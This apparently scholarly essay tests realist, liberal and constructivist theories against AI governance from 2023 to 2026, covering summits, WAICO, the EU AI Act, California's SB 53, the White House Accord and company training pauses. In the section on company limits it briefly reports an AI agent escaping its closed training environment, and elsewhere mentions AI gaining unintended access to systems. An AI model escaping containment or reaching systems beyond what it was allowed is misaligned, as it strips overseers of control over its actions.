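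In July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan for winning the AI race, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. A year later 29 countries founded WAICO, including Brazil, Ethiopia, Venezuela and Cameroon, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). None of the founders named in the article belongs to the network of institutes.

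Much of China's conduct fits power-transition theory. China had no part in drafting the OECD principles and no place in the network of institutes, and it responded with its own text and then its own organisation. Whether it signs a text also depends on who drafts it. It refused both Seoul texts of 2024, whose drafters were mostly American allies, but signed in Paris, where India was co-chair.

The text on military AI that governments adopted in Seoul in September 2024 stressed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) reports that China did not sign it. Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted much the same principle in a sentence that he and Biden published as equals. The Seoul text covered many other subjects, so China may have had other reasons not to sign. Still, the contrast suggests that Beijing objected more to the setting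 than to the principle.

The timing fits power-transition theory less well. At market exchange rates, China's economy fell from about three-quarters the size of the American economy in 2021 to under two-thirds in 2025, moving further from Organski and Kugler's 80% threshold, yet China's rule-making grew more ambitious in those years. Adjusted for local prices, China's economy has been larger than the American one for about a decade, so by that measure the theory predicts a challenge well before 2023. Of these measures, only the gap in AI model performance narrowed at the right time.

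China has also acted more mildly than a state trying to overturn an order would. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended WAICO's founding and, according to Xinhua, called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's initiative. But WAICO is outside the UN, which Fu Cong had praised in 2024 as the most representative forum for governing AI. WAICO gives China a headquarters in Shanghai and lets it choose its partners.

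A state that wants followers has to offer them something. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. Divided equally among the 134 countries of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, that is between seven and eight places a year each. China's freely downloadable models are probably worth more to these countries. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) describes China's approach as a combination of open models and the new organisation, WAICO, in a year when staff at leading American laboratories were asking Washington to help control the pace of AI development. WAICO may come to provide public goods, but so far it offers access to AI and sets no limits on it.

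The Washington summit on supply chains in June 2026 and the founding of WAICO a month later gave the United States and China a group each. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) is about this split. Hegemonic stability theorists predicted separate groups with overlapping members. Neither group has adopted binding safety rules.

### What the middle powers kept going

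The military summits come close to a controlled comparison, because China stayed out of the final texts in both Seoul and A Coruña, while the United States signed the first and refused the second. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) gives 61 supporters for the Seoul text. At A Coruña, 35 of the 85 states present signed on the day. The number rose to 40 by late February, and *A Coruña Declaration* (Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) now lists 45, about a quarter fewer than in Seoul.

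The missing American signature was not the only reason some governments held back. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, cites delegates who said that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments wary of signing anything jointly. This supports hegemonic stability theory in a slightly different way, because a leader's quarrels with its followers can weaken an agreement the leader has not joined. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) adds that the summit took place months late and lost momentum, and that no one has said whether there will be another.

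Forty-five governments, including nuclear-armed Britain, France and Pakistan, nevertheless went ahead without either power. In the outcome document, REAIM (2026), they invited each other to share their policies on military AI, visit each other's centres and consider crisis communication, all voluntarily and where national security allows. They also noted that artificial general intelligence or superintelligence might outpace the methods for checking such systems. The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025.

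The UN panel is a clearer success. Spain and Costa Rica steered the resolution that created it, and the Assembly appointed its members over American objections. Its 40 members serve for three years and report annually. In their preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, they described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may get it too late. Bengio, a co-chair, warned that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Days later, governments, companies and researchers met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum with no power to make rules.

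It is uncertain whether the panel will influence anyone. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for the developing countries, argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations) that such bodies need both political legitimacy and scientific independence, and that they decline if they lose the balance between the two. The American vote has already damaged the panel's legitimacy in the United States, which builds the most capable models. New co-chairs are preparing a second Dialogue, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urges them to organise it around the panel's findings.

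Snidal's argument that a small group of states can replace a hegemon explains which parts of AI cooperation have survived. Scientific reports, testing methods and meetings cost little, and a few willing states can supply them for everyone. But Spain, Singapore and South Korea can't exercise restraint on behalf of the United States and China.

Franklin proposes that middle powers could get around this by setting mandatory rules for every model sold in their territory, which developers would follow everywhere to keep the market. The European Union has started to do so. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models on the European market to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's voluntary code for meeting these duties, and Meta refused. The Act binds companies without an American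 signature, which no summit has done. But it applies only to models on the European market, so a laboratory can still train a model outside its rules and use it internally or supply it to its own government's armed forces.

Franklin also hopes that Europe's rift with Washington will make China more willing to listen to Europeans. He cites the association for AI safety and development that China launched around the Paris summit as a sign of openness. The idea is reasonable, but China's talks with Britain and France have produced little so far, and China didn't sign at A Coruña either, even though the hosts were European and the United States stayed away.

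### Free signatures and refused ones

Balance-of-power realists predicted that many states would sign texts without obligations, and that frontier states would refuse any wording that bound them. Nuclear weapons are again the clearest example. An expert commission that grew out of the Hague summit recommended a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use them. According to RSIS, the governments at A Coruña left this out of their text. When the General Assembly voted in 2025 on a resolution about AI and nuclear weapons, every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, including the United States and China, which had promised each other a year earlier to keep humans in control. Two leaders can quietly drop a promise to each other, but a treaty, or even a UN resolution, would give every non-nuclear state grounds to complain.

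Their prediction that states far behind would ask for binding rules was less accurate. Before the panel vote, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called for comprehensive international frameworks, but its concern was that developing countries have a fair part in shaping them. In the China-led resolution, developing countries sought training, infrastructure and technology. Most poor states seem to see AI more as something they lack than as a danger that others create, so they ask for access to it before they ask for limits on it.

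The refusals at A Coruña are harder for balance-of-power realists to explain, because signing would not have reduced either power's capabilities. Security-dilemma theorists can explain the American refusal, since they expected support to weaken once a government presented AI as a contest for dominance. Between the Seoul and A Coruña summits, the White House published its plan for winning the AI race, while the A Coruña text was as voluntary as the Seoul one.

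China's choices fit that explanation poorly. Beijing refused to endorse the Seoul texts in 2024 while publicly opposing an AI race, and it has continued to call for human control of AI in its own speeches and resolutions. Security-dilemma theorists also expected both powers to make some sacrifice for measures that are plainly about safety, but neither has done so in fourteen texts and decisions over seven years.

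## Domestic politics, companies and ideas as rival explanations

American conduct at the AI summits forced realists to treat a leader's willingness to cooperate as a separate cause. Critics of realism think the explanation should start with that willingness. They argue that governments act for the groups that keep them in office, or on beliefs about what a decent state may do, and that relative power matters less than realists suppose.

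### Interests inside the state

The best-known version of the argument from domestic interests is *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997), by the American political scientist Andrew Moravcsik. He starts from the aims of people and groups such as firms, unions and parties. In his account, a state pursues the aims of the groups its institutions represent, and whether two states clash depends on whether their aims are compatible. Unlike realists, Moravcsik thinks one can judge how much strength matters only after knowing what each government wants and how badly.

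His theory suits American AI policy because the interests are visible, as the lobbying over chip exports showed. It is harder to apply to China, where outsiders can rarely see which groups won an argument. Analysts using the theory may also infer a government's aims from its decision and then explain the decision by those aims. To avoid this, they need evidence about the groups from before the decision.

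Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) connects these interests to negotiations. Putnam described leaders as playing a two-level game, bargaining at once with foreign governments and with the legislators, firms and officials whose consent they need at home. He used the term "win-set" for the deals that these domestic groups would accept, and governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

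Suppose Washington and Beijing are negotiating how many weeks a developer must wait before deploying a new frontier model. Congress would accept up to six weeks, and Chinese leaders think anything under four is not worth the trouble of inspections, so the two sides could agree on any wait from four to six weeks. If American laboratories persuade Congress to accept no more than three, there is no deal, even though neither country's stock of chips has changed. Domestic weakness can also help a negotiator. If American negotiators can truthfully say that Congress would reject five weeks, Beijing will find it hard to push them beyond four.

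### Beliefs about rivals and weapons

Constructivists, who explain world politics by shared ideas, question the realist premise that anarchy by itself makes states compete. In *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), Alexander Wendt argued instead that states learn whether they are enemies, rivals or friends from how they treat each other. He later pointed out that 500 British nuclear weapons worry Americans less than five North Korean ones.

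The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles supports Wendt's argument. Under it the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, terms that a state worried about relative gains should have refused. Wendt gave much of the credit for the end of the Cold War to new thinking in Moscow. Realists answer that a failing economy left the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, little choice.

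Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) that an idea can restrain a powerful state. She compared the United States' use of atomic bombs in 1945 with its decisions not to use them in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. Fear of retaliation explains little of the restraint towards Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons. Tannenwald found that officials treated the bomb as a weapon a civilised country does not use. In 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained about the taboo and wanted to break it down. The taboo may be weaker among the public. In a 2017 survey by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, nearly 60% of Americans approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city if it would save 20,000 American soldiers.

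Human control over nuclear launches is the AI rule most likely to become a taboo, since the United States and China have both endorsed it. But neither government supported the UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI and nuclear weapons, which suggests that the rule is not a taboo yet. Officials who felt bound by it would have had little reason not to affirm it in front of other states. The nuclear taboo also grew after people had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and no AI accident has had a comparable effect.

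### Power filtered through politics

Some realists accept much of this criticism. In a 1998 review article, Gideon Rose gave the name "neoclassical realism" to work that keeps relative power as the main cause of foreign policy over the long run but adds two factors that affect how states respond to it. Leaders may misjudge the balance of power. They also have to draw money, people and obedience from their own society, and some states are much better at this than others. Fareed Zakaria's study of the United States after the Civil War is a standard example. The country became rich enough to be a great power decades before it behaved like one, because the federal government was too weak to turn the country's wealth into influence abroad.

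Both filters matter in AI. In January 2025, DeepSeek alarmed Americans more than was justified by the number of months Chinese models lagged behind American ones. Beijing can order Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's chips, whereas Washington has to bargain with Nvidia over selling them.

The American companies have some independent power as well. Segal notes that they understand their systems better than regulators do and could set standards that pre-empt or constrain government rules. Late in 2025 Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk while American forces were using its model in operations in Iran. A realist can point out that the state punished the firm, but the state also needed it, and a theory that treats the United States as a single actor cannot describe the quarrel.

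### Rules at home that no rival matched

Domestic rules test these explanations better than treaties do, because a government can adopt them without a foreign partner. If a state gives up frontier capability while its rival gives up nothing, balance-of-power realists have to explain why. Realism gains support if lawmakers pass only rules that don't reduce capability, or weaken those that would for fear of the rival.

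China was the first of the two leading states to regulate generative AI. Its internet regulator and six other bodies issued interim measures in July 2023. Services open to the public must uphold "core socialist values", and those able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A 2024 technical document calls for developers to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

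These rules delayed Chinese firms. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 and opened it to the general public only at the end of August. But the measures exempt research and any system that a developer does not offer to the public in China, so laboratories can train whatever models they like. The April draft was stricter, requiring accurate output and giving firms three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. The final version softened the accuracy requirement, dropped the retraining deadline and added language about encouraging innovation, at a time when Chinese firms were struggling to catch up with ChatGPT.

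Moravcsik's theory best explains why China has such rules, since its ruling party has its own reasons to control what chatbots say and did not wait for Washington to impose similar controls. Realists can explain why the rules stop where they do. China's standards body has published a safety framework that covers loss of control over AI, the danger that might justify limits on training, but compliance is voluntary.

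California's AI rules narrowed in a similar way. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should make rules that affect national security. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying it judged models by their size and not by how people used them. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue at which the full duties begin.

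California's SB 53 barely limits AI capability, but it is hard to explain by looking only at national governments, because a state government with no foreign policy wrote a frontier AI law before Congress did. A realist might answer that California is free to regulate because it isn't responsible for keeping ahead of China. That is plausible, but it means the division of authority inside the United States shapes American policy.

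The European Union's AI Act has firmer duties for frontier models. In November 2023, while the French company Mistral was lobbying against strict rules, France, Germany and Italy tried and failed to replace these duties with self-regulation. Two years later the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for some products. It said the delay would help European competitiveness.

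The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules but not the duties on frontier models, which already applied. If it had acted out of fear of losing power, it should have postponed the frontier duties first. A better explanation is that European firms of every kind would have had to comply with the high-risk rules, and so had a strong interest in delay, while the frontier duties fall mostly on American companies. For the same reason, Europe has given up little capability of its own by keeping the frontier duties.

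### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, a week after rejecting global control of AI at the United Nations, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies also promised protections against AI gaining unintended access to systems, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. In December the White House added deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies must hire outside auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board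 reviews to follow in January.

The Accord does not oblige any company to delay or limit a model. Vice President J. D. Vance praised it as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

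The Accord's timing matters more than its strength. China had made no matching promise about auditors, and Trump had been calling fears about AI a hoax that same month. Realists can say that he accepted only terms that required no sacrifice. They have more trouble explaining why he wanted an accord at all, which domestic pressure would easily explain.

### Limits that companies proposed for themselves

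Some of the companies have gone further than their government. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all laboratories accept limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. To pass each limit, a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to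 a laboratory that broke the rules.

They suggested perplexity as the common measure. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the idea a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and better models have lower scores. If a model predicted four successive words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, and perplexity is the inverse, 4. The model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Pachocki published OpenAI's own score, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as admitting that this gives competitors a clearer view of where the company stands.

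Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's scores too, and agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, but he thought perplexity was a poor basis for a limit. Developers calculate it after the first stage of training, so it misses what models gain in the second, when reinforcement learning teaches them to write code and solve problems. Companies could also game the score, and a cap would push them to put more effort into the second stage.

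Some evidence supports that last worry. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall (range 35 to 75%). A cap would then at most halve the speed of progress, though Ivanov doubts whether the result carries over to the leading closed models. If it does, and only American laboratories obeyed the cap, Chinese laboratories progressing at full speed would close a seven-month lead in about fifteen months (7 ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 14.6).

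Anthropic had announced a greater sacrifice a few hours before OpenAI's proposal. Chief executive Dario Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

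*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an estimate that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. A six-week pause is between a ninth and a quarter of that lead. The country gave up less than the company did, because the other American laboratories kept going.

| Measure | Cost to frontier capability | Did fear of a rival limit it? |
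|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules, 2023 | None directly; slower product launches | Probably, since the final text was softer than the draft |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Almost none | Partly; opponents of the stricter bill cited national security |
| EU duties on frontier models, 2025 | Little for Europe, some for American firms | Little; the proposed delay covers other rules |
| White House Accord, 2026 | None so far | Probably; it is voluntary |
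| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Real, but OpenAI gave no figure | It calls for shared rules so that cautious firms do not fall behind |
| Anthropic's training delay, 2026 | At least six weeks for one company | Yes; Amodei rejects a full stop because of authoritarian states |

The two measures that involved a clear sacrifice came from companies, and no government required either, which is a problem for any theory in which only states matter. Commercial motives may have helped, since Amodei says responsible practices attract staff and other companies then copy the practices. But a company that wanted only the reputation could have gained it by giving up less than six weeks of training.

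The companies' next requests, however, are good evidence for realism. Rival firms in one country can support a limit without fearing that the others will cheat, because their government can make them all obey it, but rival states have no government above them to do the same. In line with this difference, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks Congress for a legal speed limit on American laboratories but calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also wants talks with China on safety while export controls stay in place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills he supports that would tighten those controls. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* likewise treats the most capable systems as vital to national security.

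Lifland (2026) wants more caution than Amodei and disagrees with him about how dangerous AI is, but he also judges how long the United States can wait by its lead over China. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. Lifland therefore wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, followed by an international deal. If China insisted on racing, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

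### The reversals of 2025

US policy on AI changed several times in 2025, while the balance of power with China barely shifted. In May the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing clusters by performance and China had 15%, by Segal's figures, and Chinese models remained about seven months behind on average. Yet the new administration cancelled the requirement to report safety tests, turned against safety texts at summits, and blocked and then allowed sales of an Nvidia chip to China.

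The arrival of a new president explains the first two changes, but a vote in Congress that summer is a cleaner test. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, argued that differing state rules would hold America back against China. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, and a Democratic colleague led the effort to remove it. Tennessee is home to much of the American music industry and had passed a law against AI imitations of singers' voices. Opposition from state governments, musicians and parents' groups defeated the ban, even though its supporters had explicitly appealed to fear of China. The dispute continued in December, when Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

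In September 2026, the president who had cancelled the reporting duty was asking companies to hire safety auditors. The balance of power and the person in office had not changed, but AI models could now break into well-protected networks, and Landymore describes a public alarmed by a spate of hacks and outages. Moravcsik would expect a government to respond to frightened voters and firms. A realist could treat the models themselves as a new threat, but one from inside the country and not from a rival.

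Realists can reply to all of this that power limits governments' choices without dictating each one. On this view, if Congress wavers over state laws but never imposes a limit large enough to end the American lead, realism has explained the part that matters. The record so far is consistent with this reply. Every rule that governments have adopted is light, and lawmakers dropped the heavier versions, as one would expect when states compete. But light rules are weaker evidence for realism than they look. Many industries with no foreign rival also face them at first, because firms lobby and legislators know little about a new technology.

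### Can anything refute realism?

If heavy rules at home would surprise realists and light ones would confirm their view, the theory can at least be tested. The American political scientist John Vasquez thought realists usually escape such tests. In *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs* (1997), he borrowed a standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Scholars who amend a theory after a failure make progress if the amended version predicts something new that turns out to be true. If the amendments only explain failures away, the research programme is degenerating. Vasquez gave four reasons for calling realism degenerating: its theories keep changing shape, realists will not say which version would discredit the rest if it failed, they keep adding propositions to cover flaws, and they have few strong findings.

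Vasquez's main example was the 1930s. Waltz's two conditions for balancing, anarchy and the wish to survive, were both met, yet Britain, France and the Soviet Union were slow to combine against Hitler. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder explained this as "buck-passing", in which each state leaves the work to others because it thinks defence has the advantage. They explained the rush to war in 1914 as "chain-ganging", in which states tie themselves to reckless allies because they think attack has the advantage. Other realists added "bandwagoning", or joining the stronger side. In *The power of power politics*, the book version of his argument, Vasquez objects that realism now counts as confirmed whether states balance, pass the buck, chain-gang or bandwagon. He adds that Christensen and Snyder rely on what leaders believed about attack and defence, which is a psychological cause rather than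 a matter of power.

Part of the problem is arithmetic. If a theory has an even chance of fitting any given case by luck, it will fit about half the time. If four versions of a theory each have that chance independently, at least one will fit in about 15 cases out of 16. Finding that some version of realism fits a case is then almost no evidence for realism as a whole.

Several realists answered in the same issue of the journal. Waltz (1997), in *Evaluating Theories*, replied that the final test of a theory is explanation rather than prediction, and that facts can't simply refute a theory because observers need theory to interpret them. He also objected to grouping all realists together when their assumptions differ. Walt (1997), in *The Progressive Power of Realism*, answered that historians and philosophers of science had largely abandoned Lakatos's model, and that Vasquez had mistaken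 healthy disagreement among realists for decay. Schweller, in *New Realist Research on Alliances*, argued that the newer work refines Waltz's claim about balancing rather than refuting it. Two years later Moravcsik and Jeffrey Legro made a charge like Vasquez's in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?* In *Brother, Can You Spare a Paradigm?* (Feaver, Hellman and colleagues), Peter Feaver replied that they had defined realism too narrowly. He argued that realists also make claims about consequences, so a state may ignore the balance of power but will suffer for it.

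Vasquez's complaint could easily apply to realist accounts of AI policy. Realists can explain a US ban on chip sales to China as balancing, and a decision to allow the sales as an attempt to make a rival dependent. They can explain China's refusal of the chips as avoiding dependence, and smuggling by Chinese firms as catching up. If nobody had fixed the predictions beforehand, all four outcomes would have counted as support for realism.

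When each version of realism is judged by its own predictions, some fail, as the early form of hegemonic stability theory did at the summits. Walt is therefore right that variety among realists can be a strength, but only if they abandon the versions that fail. Waltz's defence is less helpful here. A theory that explains broad patterns without predicting may be a good one, but a negotiator cannot use it to determine whether a particular limit on AI is achievable.

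Neoclassical realists face the same danger more acutely, because they can add a new domestic filter to explain each case. Theorists who reject realism face it too, since anyone can discover a preference or a norm after the event. Amodei's proposed speed limit is a chance to make all of them commit to predictions in advance. Balance-of-power realists would be wrong if Congress made American laboratories wait 60 to 90 days, at a real loss of capability, while China did nothing comparable. They should expect Congress to reject the limit, shorten it until it sacrifices little capability, or pass it only with tighter controls on China's chips. Moravcsik's followers should expect the result to depend on which firms and voters care most, regardless of the size of the lead over China.
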